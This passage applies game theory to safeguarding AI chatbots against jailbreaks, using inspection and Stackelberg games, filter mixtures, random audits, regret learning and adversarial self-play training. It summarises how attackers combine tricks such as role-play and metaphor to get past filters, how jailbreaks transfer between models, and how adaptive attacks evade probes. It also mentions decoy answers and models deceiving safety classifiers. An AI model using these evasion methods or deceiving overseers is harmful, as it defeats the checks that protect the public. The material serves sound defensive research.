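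False alarms also weaken deterrence slightly, because a user whom the company may punish anyway has less to lose by breaking the rules. If an inspection wrongly penalises an honest request with probability α, the break-even rate is

g/(λ(g + L) − αL).

With λ = 0.8, a false-alarm rate of 1% raises this only from 12.5% to 12.6%. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, likewise concluded that announcing the inspection procedure leads to legal behaviour under reasonable assumptions, even when false alarms are possible. The better reason to keep false alarms rare is that they harm honest users.

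### Airports, patrols and unstable optima

Inspector leadership is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. In a Stackelberg security game, the leader has too few guards or inspectors to cover every target. It announces how likely it is to cover each one, and the attacker picks the target with the highest expected payoff.

Suppose an AI company's traffic is half biology requests and half hacking requests, and reviewers can read a fifth of the total. An attacker gains 4 from a successful biology request or 1 from a successful hacking request, and loses 6 if detected in either case. If reviewers read a fifth of each kind, the attacker asks about biology and expects to gain 2. The best plan is to read 34% of biology requests and 6% of hacking requests, which cuts the expected gain to 0.59 for either kind. Reviewers should therefore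 sample at random within each category, but read a larger share where attackers have more to gain. To deter both kinds of attack completely, they would have to read 40% of biology requests and 14% of hacking requests, or 27% of the total.

Security agencies have used such schedules for years. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have guided patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, in the US Coast Guard and in the Federal Air Marshals Service, and have saved the US government more than $100 million. The savings do not measure how many attacks the schedules deterred, which is much harder to observe.

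These models usually assume that a follower who is indifferent between two responses will choose the one the leader prefers. In June 2026, Bulinski, White and Nguyen showed in *Pure or Unstable* how much can depend on this assumption. They call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another response that is just as good for the follower but worse for the leader. They fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's at random from any continuous distribution. With probability one, the leader's optimal commitment is then unique and either pure or both mixed and unstable.

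We can divide the leader's possible mixtures into regions according to the follower's best response. Within each region the leader's payoff is linear, so it is highest at a corner. A corner that mixes two or more actions lies on the border with another region, where the follower is indifferent between two responses. The leader would be indifferent between them only by coincidence.

In Bulinski and colleagues' simplest example, the leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and the follower wants to match the leader's choice. The leader's payoffs are a and b in the top row, and c and d in the bottom row. If the leader's best commitment is to choose each row half the time, the follower is indifferent between the columns. The leader then expects (a + c)/2 if the follower picks the left column and (b + d)/2 if the follower picks the right one. If the payoffs are drawn from a continuous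 distribution, these two values differ with probability one.

This problem does not arise in zero-sum games, because when the follower is indifferent, the leader is too. The optimal mixtures in the two-filter game and the threshold game are therefore stable in this sense. An inspection rate of exactly 10% is unstable because attackers lose nothing by violating, and if they violate, the company suffers the harm from 90% of their requests.

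To avoid this, the company can inspect slightly more often than the break-even rate. At 11%, an attacker loses 0.1 on average per harmful request, and the additional inspections cost the company only 0.01c per request. Bulinski and colleagues warn against getting too close to the unstable point, because a follower's small mistake can still do the leader a lot of harm. If attackers might go ahead despite an expected loss of up to δ, the company needs a rate above (g + δ)/(g + L), which is 15% when δ = 0.5. A similar margin covers small errors in the company's estimate of g.

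### Proposals for auditing AI and people

Kim and colleagues propose using security games to oversee AI development as well as its use. One application is checking training data. Someone who rates answers can corrupt a model by submitting false ratings, and Kim and colleagues cite work in which poisoning 1–5% of such data noticeably shifted the model's behaviour. If a company always rechecks the same kinds of ratings, an attacker can learn to avoid them, so Kim and colleagues recommend random rechecks, weighted towards the data with the most influence on the model.

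They would allocate evaluators in the same way before a model's release. Medical errors may be rarer than coding errors but do more damage, and an evaluation plan should account for both frequency and harm. Another proposal is to treat the assignment of tasks to AI models as a security game, since models differ in cost and in how they fail. Both proposals require someone to put numbers on the payoffs. This is harder for language models than for airports, because an airport can list its terminals but a language model's possible failures are open-ended.

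Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, drop the assumption that followers break ties in the leader's favour. They study an agency that pays people according to what they report about themselves and audits some of the reports. The agency announces an audit probability for each possible report. The people then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency.

In their example, half of the people qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. Falsely claiming the higher payment brings a penalty of 4 if an audit reveals it, and each audit costs the agency 1. If the agency audits a share p of high claims, a person who qualifies for 1 can expect 2 − 4p from lying, which equals the honest payment when p is 25%. The agency values a truthful low claim at 3, a truthful high claim at 4 and a false claim at 0. If it audits slightly more than 25% of high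 claims, everyone reports truthfully and it gets just under 1.875 per person. If it audits exactly 25%, people who qualify for 1 gain nothing by being honest, and if they all lie the agency gets only 0.25 per person.

Any audit rate above 25% works, and there is always a slightly lower rate that also works and costs less, so no exact optimum exists. Das and colleagues give a fast algorithm that gets as close to optimal as the agency likes. They also show that, under certain assumptions, the agency gains nothing by waiting to see the overall pattern of reports before it sets its audit rates. One assumption is that no individual can noticeably affect that pattern. This may hold for welfare claims, but a single attacker with thousands of accounts could change the pattern of requests to an AI service.

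The same model might apply to companies that give security researchers fuller access to an AI system based on what the researchers say about their work. An attacker who lied would get more capable help but could lose access after an audit.

### Sampling some traffic or screening all of it

Random sampling makes sense when a company can't afford to check everything, but AI companies increasingly can, at least with a cheap check. According to *Exstill* (2026), which summarises published accounts, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all use a cheap screen that passes suspicious cases to a costlier check.

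Anthropic's version uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model it protects. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. People trying to break the system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours.

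Google DeepMind's probes look for requests that would help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) accept the probe's verdict when its score is very high or very low, and send the rest, about 8% of cases, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse of GPT-5's reasoning models first use a classifier to recognise the topic, then a reasoning model to decide whether the user may see the answer. *Exstill* adds that, for Astra, OpenAI also monitors the model's own conduct whenever it uses tools, which takes significant computing power.

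Convexity again determines whether it is better to look briefly at everything or closely at a random sample. Kolokoltsov and colleagues cite a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for an inspector who divides effort between two inspectees. The inspector should concentrate on one of them, chosen at random, if the probability of detection is convex in effort, and spread the effort over both if it is concave.

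For example, suppose a full review detects 80% of harmful conversations, and a company can fully review only half of its conversations. If a review with half the effort detects only 20%, the company should fully review a random half and detect 40% overall. If the shorter review detects 60%, the company should give it to every conversation. Human review is probably closer to the first, convex case, because someone who reads only part of a conversation can miss what makes it harmful. Probes have made automated checks strongly concave, like the second case, because they detect most of what a large classifier would with very little computing.

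Screening also makes better use of the more expensive check. Suppose a company can afford to run that check on 5.5% of traffic, and the check never misses. Choosing the traffic at random catches 5.5% of harmful requests. Using a probe to choose it catches 90%, if the selected traffic includes 90% of harmful requests. With s = 0.5 and one detection ending the attack, the attacker succeeds before being caught 90% of the time with random selection and 5% of the time with the probe.

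However, requests that the probe lets through never reach the costlier check. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. An attacker who finds a kind of request that the probe always passes can repeat it without risk, whereas a random sample would include it as often as any other request. The company could use most of its costlier checks on the requests the probe selects and the rest on a random sample of everything else. If that sample covers 0.5% of the remaining traffic, an attacker who evades the probe has a 14% chance of being caught within 30 requests and a 78% chance within 300. This is too slow to stop an attack that works on the first few tries, but it could reveal a weakness that many attackers exploit.

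The random sample also measures how much the screen misses. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations that the probe passed and find nothing harmful, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such conversations are harmful, provided the reviewers would have recognised the harm.

A screen deters people only if detection has consequences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists both blocking safeguards and monitoring. Blocking can be very effective. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without its separate biological classifiers rarely refused requests to help evade screening, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them all. But an attacker who only gets a refusal can try again, as Anthropic's testers did 198,000 times.

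Even a small risk of losing the account would change that. If we treat the testers' one serious success as a rate of 1 in 198,000 attempts, and each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the attack, an attacker would find the weakness before being caught only 0.5% of the time. The true figure would be higher because real attackers learn from their failures and can share what they learn. An attacker with several hundred replaceable accounts would probably still get through.

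## Unknown payoffs and attacks missing from the model

Calculating each mixture so far required knowing the payoffs. In the two-filter game, the defender needed all four success rates to work out that it should use F1 40% of the time. A company has to estimate these rates, and it can't test attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

### What the defender has to know

To compute a mixture, a defender needs to know:

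- how often each attack succeeds against each defence
- how much harm each success does
- how much it costs to refuse an honest request
- what the attacker wants.

Success rates are the easiest of these to measure, but the automated judges that score most tests are unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares them with 6,642 human labels. One judge had flagged every labelled answer as harmful, but people agreed about only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recent judges gave success rates about 30% apart on the same models.

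Harm is much harder to measure. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* recorded whether the model complied, so malicious code that would not run still counted as harmful. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, uses measures such as success rate, stability and transfer to other models to compare attacks. An attack can score high on all of these without producing an answer that helps anyone do something dangerous.

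Companies can count how often they refuse honest users, but they must judge how bad a refusal is relative to a jailbreak. In the threshold game, lowering the loss assigned to refusing everyone from 0.5 to 0.1 cut the benefit of randomising from 14% to under 0.01%. The defender usually also has to guess the attacker's aims.

### Small errors do limited damage

Suppose every estimated payoff is within d of the true payoff. Let V be the value of the true game and V′ the value of the estimated game. The defender solves the estimated game and uses the resulting mixed strategy in the true game.

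1. An expected payoff is an average of entries in the table. For any pair of strategies, the two tables therefore give expected payoffs within d of each other.
2. The computed mixture concedes V′ in the estimated game, so it concedes at most V′ + d in the true game.
3. The truly optimal mixture concedes V in the true game, so it concedes at most V + d in the estimated game. The computed mixture does at least as well there, so V′ is at most V + d.
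4. The computed mixture therefore concedes at most V + 2d in the true game.

If the defender in the two-filter game overestimates the rates of 0.1 and 0.6 by 0.05 and underestimates the rates of 0.7 and 0.2 by 0.05, it will use each filter half the time. The attacker's success rate then rises from 0.40 to 0.45, which is within the limit of 0.50. The increase can also reach the full 2d. If a single attack gets past one filter 40% of the time and the other 50% of the time, errors of 0.05 can make both rates look like 45%, and the defender may pick the worse filter, which raises the attacker's success rate by 0.10.

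Bhargav, Sundaram and Ghasemi (2025), in *Sensor Scheduling in Intrusion Detection Games with Uncertain Payoffs*, use this argument for a defender who points sensors at an intruder's possible paths without knowing how reliable the sensors are. They prove the 2d limit for an intruder who plays badly and a looser limit of 5d for one who plays the equilibrium of the true game. The 5d limit is unnecessary because their proof of the 2d limit works for any intruder.

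More testing reduces random errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,000 attempts at each of the four combinations of attack and filter will put all four estimates within 0.05 of the truth, with 95% confidence. But more testing doesn't correct a biased judge. If only harm counts and the judge inflates every success rate by the same factor, the bias doesn't change the optimal mixture. A bias that differs between attacks can change it, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports such a bias. The Best-of-N attack, which makes thousands of attempts per request, benefits disproportionately from the judge's false alarms.

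Suppose half of A1's apparent successes are false alarms, so that its true success rates are 0.05 against F1 and 0.3 against F2. A defender who doesn't know this still uses F1 40% of the time and concedes 0.4 to A2. The best mixture would concede 0.267, but always using F2 would concede only 0.3, so the defender's mixture is worse than the best fixed filter.

### An attack that nobody listed

Now add an attack A3 that beats either filter with probability 0.9.

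| | Filter F1 | Filter F2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Attack A2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Attack A3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the defender uses F1 with probability p, A3 succeeds with probability 0.9p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9, so randomising works no better against A3 than using either filter alone. A defender who has tested only A1 and A2 will compute a value of 0.4, even if all four estimates are exact. Leaving A3 out of the table is equivalent to estimating its success rate as 0, an error of 0.9, which makes the 2d limit too loose to be useful. Running both filters together barely helps, since A3 gets past the pair at least 80% of the time.

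A weaker unlisted attack does less damage. If A3 beat each filter half the time, the 40:60 mixture would concede 0.5, still less than the 0.6 that F2 concedes alone. The benefit of randomising disappears once A3 beats both filters at least 60% of the time.

Attacks that work against several defences are common. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) covers 33 attacks on 20 open-weight models. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer when it was strong against the first model and when the two models had similar internal representations of harmless prompts. The study tested chatbots, but guard classifiers built from similar language models may well share weaknesses. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, a model trained to discover new jailbreak strategies succeeded 73% of the time against one existing defence and 57% of the time when its attacks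 were transferred to another.

A known jailbreak also tends to have close variants that the model doesn't list. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* maps prompts by meaning and shows that successful jailbreaks form dense clusters. A defence that predicted and blocked nearby jailbreaks reduced these clusters to isolated points. This suggests that defenders can block some variations on a known attack, though perhaps not a wholly new one.

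### When attackers combine tricks

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who always has more attacks than the defender can prepare for. The attacker hides a harmful goal by combining k "skills", such as metaphor, technical jargon or role-play. The defender divides a limited amount of effort, c, among the combinations. One unit of effort blocks one combination for one goal every time, and half a unit blocks it half the time.

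Suppose first that the attacker has a single goal and that there are N combinations, with N at least c. The attacker picks the combination with the weakest defence, so the defender does best by spreading its effort evenly. It then blocks each combination with probability c/N, and the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − c/N. If there are several goals, one unit of effort spread over a goal's combinations raises the chance of blocking that goal by 1/N. The defender gains most from the most common goal and spends everything on it, so the value of the game is

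1 − (c/N) × (probability of the most common goal).

The number of combinations of k skills grows very fast with k. With 50 skills there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. The table shows the value for one goal and 40 units of effort. The last column assumes that each skill makes the answer a fifth less useful to the attacker.

| Skills combined, k | Combinations, N | Attacker's success rate | Success rate × usefulness |
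|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 0.967 | 0.619 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 0.998 | 0.511 |

Randomising can't help the defender here. If it completely blocked 40 randomly chosen combinations instead of spreading its effort, each combination would still be blocked with probability only 40/19,600. However the defender randomises, the blocking probabilities across all 19,600 combinations add up to at most 40, so at least one combination is blocked with probability 40/19,600 or less.

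The last column reflects a refinement that Wu and colleagues make in an appendix. A harmful request wrapped in a poem, a metaphor and a set of cooking instructions may get past the filter, but the attacker then has to extract something usable from the reply. If usefulness falls towards zero as the number of skills k grows, the attacker's best choice is a finite number of skills, which is two in the table.

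In their experiments, having more skills helped the attacker, though less than the formula implies. An automated attacker rewrote harmful requests using a list of skills, found the combinations that GPT-3.5 refused least often, and focused on those. The share of attempts that got past the filters and gave at least slight help was 20% with two skills to choose from, 31% with five and 45% with ten. Combining skills in pairs raised it to 50%. If we choose c to match the 20%, the single-goal formula predicts 84% for ten skills and 96% for the 45 pairs. The comparison is rough, because nobody re-optimised the defence for each list and an attempt counted only if the answer was also useful.

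### Whether one defence protects against other attacks

The formula assumes that effort spent on one combination gives no protection against any other, but real filters generalise better than that. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave a defender one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote 1,000 similar attacks for each strategy, and the researchers fine-tuned a guard classifier on them. Attack success fell by a factor of more than 240 for the same kinds of attack and more than 15 for variants the guard had not seen, such as requests in Morse code when it had been trained on requests in Caesar cipher or ASCII code. Refusals of ordinary requests barely rose.

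Even slight generalisation changes the result of the game. With 40 units of defensive effort spread over 19,600 triples of skills, the attacker's success rate is 0.998 if there is no generalisation. If effort spent on one triple is 1% as effective against every other triple, the rate falls to about 0.60, and at 2.5% it falls to zero.

Wu and colleagues do consider transfer in their appendix, where they limit the total protection that any one combination can receive from effort spent anywhere. This limit doesn't rule out defending once and covering everything, although they argue that it does. If effort on one combination fully protected all the others, each of the others would receive protection only from that effort and from effort on itself, so the limit could hold while a single unit of effort blocked every attack. To preserve the attacker's advantage, the model would have to limit the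 total protection that each unit of effort can provide. If that limit is L, the attacker's success rate is at least 1 − Lc/N, which again approaches 1 as the number of combinations grows.

Which assumption is more accurate probably depends on how new the attack is. Peng and colleagues tested variants of strategies that the guard already had examples of, and did not redesign them to beat the updated guard. *Steering Beyond the Support* reports that defences that trigger refusals by adjusting a model's internal activity fail on unseen jailbreaks when they are fitted to known ones. The no-transfer formula is best read as a warning about strategies that have little in common with earlier ones.

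### Planting false weak points

Wu and colleagues propose to avoid the growth in combinations by misleading the attacker. The defender appears to comply with some harmful requests but returns harmless, uninformative answers. The attacker concludes that these combinations work and concentrates on them, and the defender puts its effort there. One unit of effort is then enough for each goal, however many combinations exist. With 40 units of effort and 40 equally common goals, the attacker's success rate falls to zero, from 98% for single skills and nearly 100% for triples.

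This result depends on the attacker believing the false answers. An adaptive attacker who knows about the trick can always succeed by trying any other combination, since the defender has put all its effort into the decoys. The theorem comparing the two defences therefore compares two attackers, one of whom is easier to fool, and doesn't lower the value of the original game.

The experiment doesn't test the deception either. The researchers forced their automated attacker onto the combinations with the strongest defences, and its success fell by 40–71% across four models. That estimates the benefit of fooling an attacker completely, but not how often the deception would work. Even under these conditions, about 31% of attempts on GPT-4 succeeded.

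An attacker can often check an answer by running the code or asking another model about the recipe. Automated attackers may be easier to fool, since they depend on judges that make many mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research in which models gave harmful-sounding but deceptive answers that fooled safety classifiers. The worst drawback is that honest users may rely on a deliberately useless answer, whereas after a refusal they would know to rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

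### Learning the payoffs during play

A defender who doesn't know the success rates can adjust its mixture as attacks arrive. The standard method is multiplicative weights. The defender gives every filter an initial weight of 1. After each attack, it multiplies each filter's weight by β^loss, where β is slightly below 1 and the loss is the harm the filter would have let through. It then picks the next filter at random, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight.

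The method keeps regret low. Regret is the defender's total loss minus the loss it would have had from using the best single filter throughout. For K filters, T attacks, losses between 0 and 1 and a suitable β, the average regret per attack is at most

√(ln K/(2T)) + (ln K)/T.

With two filters and 1,000 attacks, this bound is 0.019. The value of the game is 0.4, so whatever proportions of A1 and A2 the attacker used, one of the filters would have conceded at most 0.4 on average. The defender therefore concedes at most 0.419 on average, without knowing the table in advance. If the attacker learns by a similar method, the average payoff approaches the value of the game at a rate of about 1/√T, according to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019).

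*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) extends the method to attacks that the defender has not listed. A company divides its security budget among the routes into its network, and learns that a route exists only when someone attacks through it. The attacker's average profit still approaches what it would have been under the best fixed division of the budget. The company doesn't need to know the attacker's goal beforehand, because it learns this from where the attacks go. A company that had to plan in advance might spread its budget evenly over a hundred targets when the attacker wanted only one.

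Barth and colleagues' result requires that the company can move its budget freely, that it sees each attack afterwards, and that no single attack is catastrophic. They point out the reason for the last condition, which is that a company can't use what it learns from a catastrophe if there is no next round.

A defender can also have low regret and still lose a lot. Against A3, a defender choosing between F1 and F2 loses 0.9 per attack but has no regret, because neither filter would have done better. It needs a new filter, and Peng and colleagues tried to build one from a single example.

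The requirement to see each attack is especially hard to meet with a chatbot. A blocked jailbreak leaves a record, but a successful one looks like an ordinary conversation unless someone recognises the harm. Models of learning often assume that the defender can observe successful attacks too. In Bhargav and colleagues' game, the defender always learns which path the intruder took, even if every sensor on it failed. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026), the defender doesn't know who the attackers are or how many there are, but sees the total number of attacks on each target.

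*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) shows how much depends on this feedback, using the example of a filter that must guess whether each email is spam and loses 1 for every wrong guess. If the filter never finds out which guesses were wrong, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of emails, n, so it never learns. In another version, the filter can choose to take a set loss to find out what an email really was. If that loss is at most 1/2, the best achievable regret grows roughly like √n. If it is higher, regret grows like n^(2/3). Over a million emails, ignoring constant factors, regret would be 1,000 with the smaller loss, 10,000 with the larger one, and a million with no feedback.

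A chatbot company that reviews a random sample of allowed conversations gets the same kind of information as the spam filter gets from the paid option. Refusing requests at random doesn't provide this information, because a refusal doesn't reveal whether the request was harmful.

Regret is also an imperfect measure against an adaptive attacker, because it compares the defender with a fixed filter facing the same attacks, when the attacker would have sent that filter different ones. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (2011) addresses this by letting the attacker in the comparison adjust to the defender's last few moves. A longer memory of those moves makes the comparison more realistic but makes it harder for the defender to keep regret low.

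### When the attacker's aims are unknown

Uncertainty about the attacker's aims matters less for a minimax mixture than uncertainty about success rates. The 40:60 mixture concedes 0.4 to both A1 and A2, so the defender doesn't need to know which one the attacker prefers. But the mixture is designed for an attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible, and real attackers may not want that.

A Bayesian defender instead assigns probabilities to different types of attacker. Suppose some attackers want malware and can only use A1, while the others want chemical recipes and can only use A2. If a share q of them want malware and the defender uses F1 with probability p, the expected loss is

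q(0.6 − 0.5p) + (1 − q)(0.2 + 0.5p).

The loss is linear in p, so the defender should always use F1 if q is above one half and always use F2 if q is below it. At q = 0.7, always using F1 gives a loss of 0.28, compared with 0.4 for the mixture. But if the defender has misjudged q and it is actually 0.3, always using F1 gives a loss of 0.52.

A robust defender considers a range of values for q and prepares for the worst one. If q is between 0.6 and 0.8, F1 is still the best choice, with a loss of at most 0.34. If q could be between 0.4 and 0.8, the best choice is again the 40:60 mixture. Randomising here protects a defender who doesn't know which type is more common, and a defender with good evidence about that doesn't need it.

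The same approach works for uncertain success rates. Suppose the defender knows only that A1 beats F2 between 40% and 80% of the time. It should solve the game using 80%. It would then use each filter half the time and concede at most 0.45, whereas with the original mixture it could concede 0.52.

Bayesian models can also include attacks that the defender has never seen. *CyGym* (2025) describes a simulated computer network in which the attacker's private "zero-day", an exploit unknown to the defender, is drawn from a known probability distribution. In the two-filter game, a defender who thinks there is a 10% chance that the attacker has A3 would expect to lose 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45. The mixture stays the same because A3 beats both filters equally often, but the estimate helps the company decide how much a third filter would be worth. It is hard to choose a sensible probability for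 an attack that nobody has imagined.

If attackers of different types arrive over time, the defender can learn which mixture works best without knowing which type comes next. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) gives a method for doing this in security games, with average regret of at most 2√(k/T) for k attacker types and T attacks. With four types and 10,000 attacks, the bound is 0.04, regardless of the number of targets. The defender still needs a list of the possible types.

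The attacker's aims matter more for deterrence, because the sampling rate needed depends on how much the attacker values success compared with keeping the account. We can't infer that from data on success rates.

### Average losses and worst outcomes

All these values are averages over the defender's random draws. A defender who judges a mixture by its worst draw gains nothing by randomising, because that draw is never better than the best fixed choice. In the two-filter game, the attacker's success rate can reach 0.7 when the defender draws F1, while always using F2 limits it to 0.6. In the threshold game with c = 0.5, refusing everything gives a loss of exactly 0.5. The optimal mixture has an average loss of 0.432, but it sometimes answers everything, and then the loss can be almost 1.

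The average is a good guide when many attackers each do a little harm and the system makes a fresh draw for each one. If thousands of attackers try once each against the 40:60 mixture, close to 40% will succeed. If the company instead makes one draw for the whole deployment and everyone uses A2, there is a 40% chance that 70% of them succeed.

A single catastrophe can't average out in this way, but cutting its probability from 0.6 to 0.4 is still an improvement, even though the worst outcome is just as bad. A company that needs to keep the probability below 1% can't do so by choosing at random between F1 and F2, and would need better filters.

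## Training towards an equilibrium and testing how close it is

A defender can use multiplicative weights to learn a good mixture of existing filters. A company that trains a model or a guard classifier also has to create the options to be mixed, by adjusting up to billions of parameters, and the existence theorems give no method for doing this. Glicksberg's proof obtains its equilibrium as a limit of approximate fixed points, without a practical way to compute it. Linear programming (a standard method of optimising under linear constraints) finds the optimal mixture for a finite table, but it needs the whole table, and a table of prompts would have about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ rows.

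### Gradient steps can go round in circles

Neural networks learn by gradient steps, small changes to the parameters that each improve the result slightly. The obvious way to train for a game is to let both sides take gradient steps against each other. This can fail even in a very simple game. Suppose the payoff is xy, where the attacker picks x to raise it and the defender picks y to lower it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both sides move at once with step size η, then

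x becomes x + ηy, and y becomes y − ηx.

The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The players therefore spiral outwards, however small the steps. With η = 0.1, they are about 145 times as far from the equilibrium after 1,000 steps as they were at the start. If they take turns updating instead, they circle the equilibrium without spiralling outwards.

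The two-filter game has the same structure. If the attacker uses A1 with probability q and the defender uses F1 with probability p, the payoff is

0.4 + (q − 0.5)(0.4 − p),

which is xy plus a constant. When the defender uses F1 too rarely, the attacker shifts towards A1. The defender responds with more F1, the attacker shifts to A2, and so on.

In small games, when both sides use multiplicative weights, their average strategies approach an equilibrium even if their current strategies keep changing. A defender with two filters can therefore use each one with its average probability over training. For neural networks, the equivalent is to keep many past versions and pick one at random. Averaging the versions' parameters produces a different network without this guarantee.

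Something similar seems to happen when language models train against each other. According to *DACE* (2026), the attacker tends to settle on a few rewarding strategies while the defender loses its resistance to earlier ones. *DACE* therefore rewards the attacker for variety and trains the defender on old attacks as well as new ones. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which uses one model as both attacker and defender, also replays past failures.

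### Adding one best response at a time

The double-oracle method avoids cycling by keeping every strategy it has found. It has four steps:

1. Start with a few strategies for each side and solve that small game exactly.
2. Find each side's best response to the other's mixture, searching all possible strategies.
3. Add any best response that improves on the small game's value.
4. Repeat until neither side can improve.

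Attack A3, for example, got past both F1 and F2 with probability 0.9. Suppose the defender can train a third filter, F3, that lets A3 through with probability 0.1 but lets A1 and A2 through with probability 0.8.

| Round | Filters | Attacks | Value of the small game | Improvement found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1, F2 | A1, A2 | 0.400 | A3 succeeds with probability 0.9 |
| 2 | F1, F2 | A1, A2, A3 | 0.900 | F3 cuts A3 to 0.1 |
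| 3 | F1, F2, F3 | A1, A2, A3 | 0.567 | None |

The defender ends up using F1 about 23% of the time, F2 35% and F3 42%, and the attacker uses each attack a third of the time. The best single filter would concede 0.8.

If both sides have finitely many strategies and step 2 finds exact best responses, the method eventually stops at an equilibrium of the full game. If the search in round 1 had missed A3, the method would have stopped there and returned a value of 0.4.

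Exact best responses are hard to compute for neural networks. In *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who alters pictures at random, within a size limit, to fool a group of classifiers. They proved that deciding whether any such attack can reach a given expected error rate against every classifier is NP-hard. Their proof shows that even deciding whether a single alteration can fool all the classifiers at once is NP-hard. An exact best response to a mixture of the classifiers would answer that question, so step 2 is NP-hard too.

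Small instances can still be solvable. Gross and colleagues used their program to verify several groups of networks that sorted handwritten digits or traffic signs into two classes. They also proved that an attacker facing C classifiers on a dataset of X pictures never needs more than (X + 1)ᶜ attacks. A result by Bohnenblust and colleagues lowers this limit to C for an optimal attack.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note another problem, storage, in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*. Two earlier algorithms would have had to store every past strategy of both sides. Their method keeps a fixed number of image classifiers, improves each by gradient steps, and gives more weight to those with lower losses. The result is a true mixture, from which the defender draws a classifier. They prove that an idealised version of the method, which updates continuously,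 converges to an equilibrium, but a computer has to take separate steps with a limited number of networks.

*DARWIN* (2026) describes a method for language models that is close to the attacker's half of double oracle. The method keeps old jailbreak strategies in a growing pool, removes redundant ones, and trains an external guard against the pool. It does not keep a mixture of old defences.

### Language models that train against each other

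A single language model can play a mixed strategy because it draws its replies at random, so a defender doesn't necessarily need several models to reach an equilibrium, whereas it might need several image classifiers. But random replies also help an attacker who can try again.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker disguised harmful requests and made harmless ones look suspicious, and the defender replied to them. A guard classifier scored each exchange, and the defender lost points for harmful replies and for refusing harmless requests. The training started from 26,000 requests, half of them harmful, and covered only attacks that the model could write in ordinary language in a single message.

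In a 2025 talk, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Natasha Jaques, a senior researcher on the project, reported up to 95% fewer harmful outputs and 5% more refusals. The 95% is a best case, and the average improvement on tests with harmful requests was between 33% and 45% for four ordinary models. An attack that plans over several messages still succeeded on 66% of requests to the largest model, down from 76%.

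Training both the attacker and the defender produced more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. When they trained both, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

AdvGame, released in December 2025, uses separate models for the attacker and defender. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy, because it can win by making the defender produce gibberish. AdvGame's attacker instead wins by getting the defender to comply with a harmful request or deflect a harmless one. This makes the game non-zero-sum, so the minimax theorems don't apply to it. A judge compares pairs of replies rather than scoring each one separately.

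The table shows attack success rates on Qwen2.5-7B. TAP is similar to PAIR but explores several lines of attack at once.

| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's own attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

AdvGame did much better against readable attacks, the kind it had trained against, but no better against GCG's strings of characters. The Llama version complied with 69.9% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, down from 98.8% before training.

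One set of fixed jailbreaks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Qwen trained with AdvGame. When the attacker wasn't trained to jailbreak, the rate was 16.6%. AdvGame normally generates training examples with models whose parameters are slowly changing averages of past parameters. When the current models generated the examples instead, the rate rose to 49.5%. Averaging therefore made far more difference than training the attacker, which is consistent with two players overreacting to each other's latest move. But the convergence results for averaged strategies don't cover this method, because it averages parameters rather than mixing past models.

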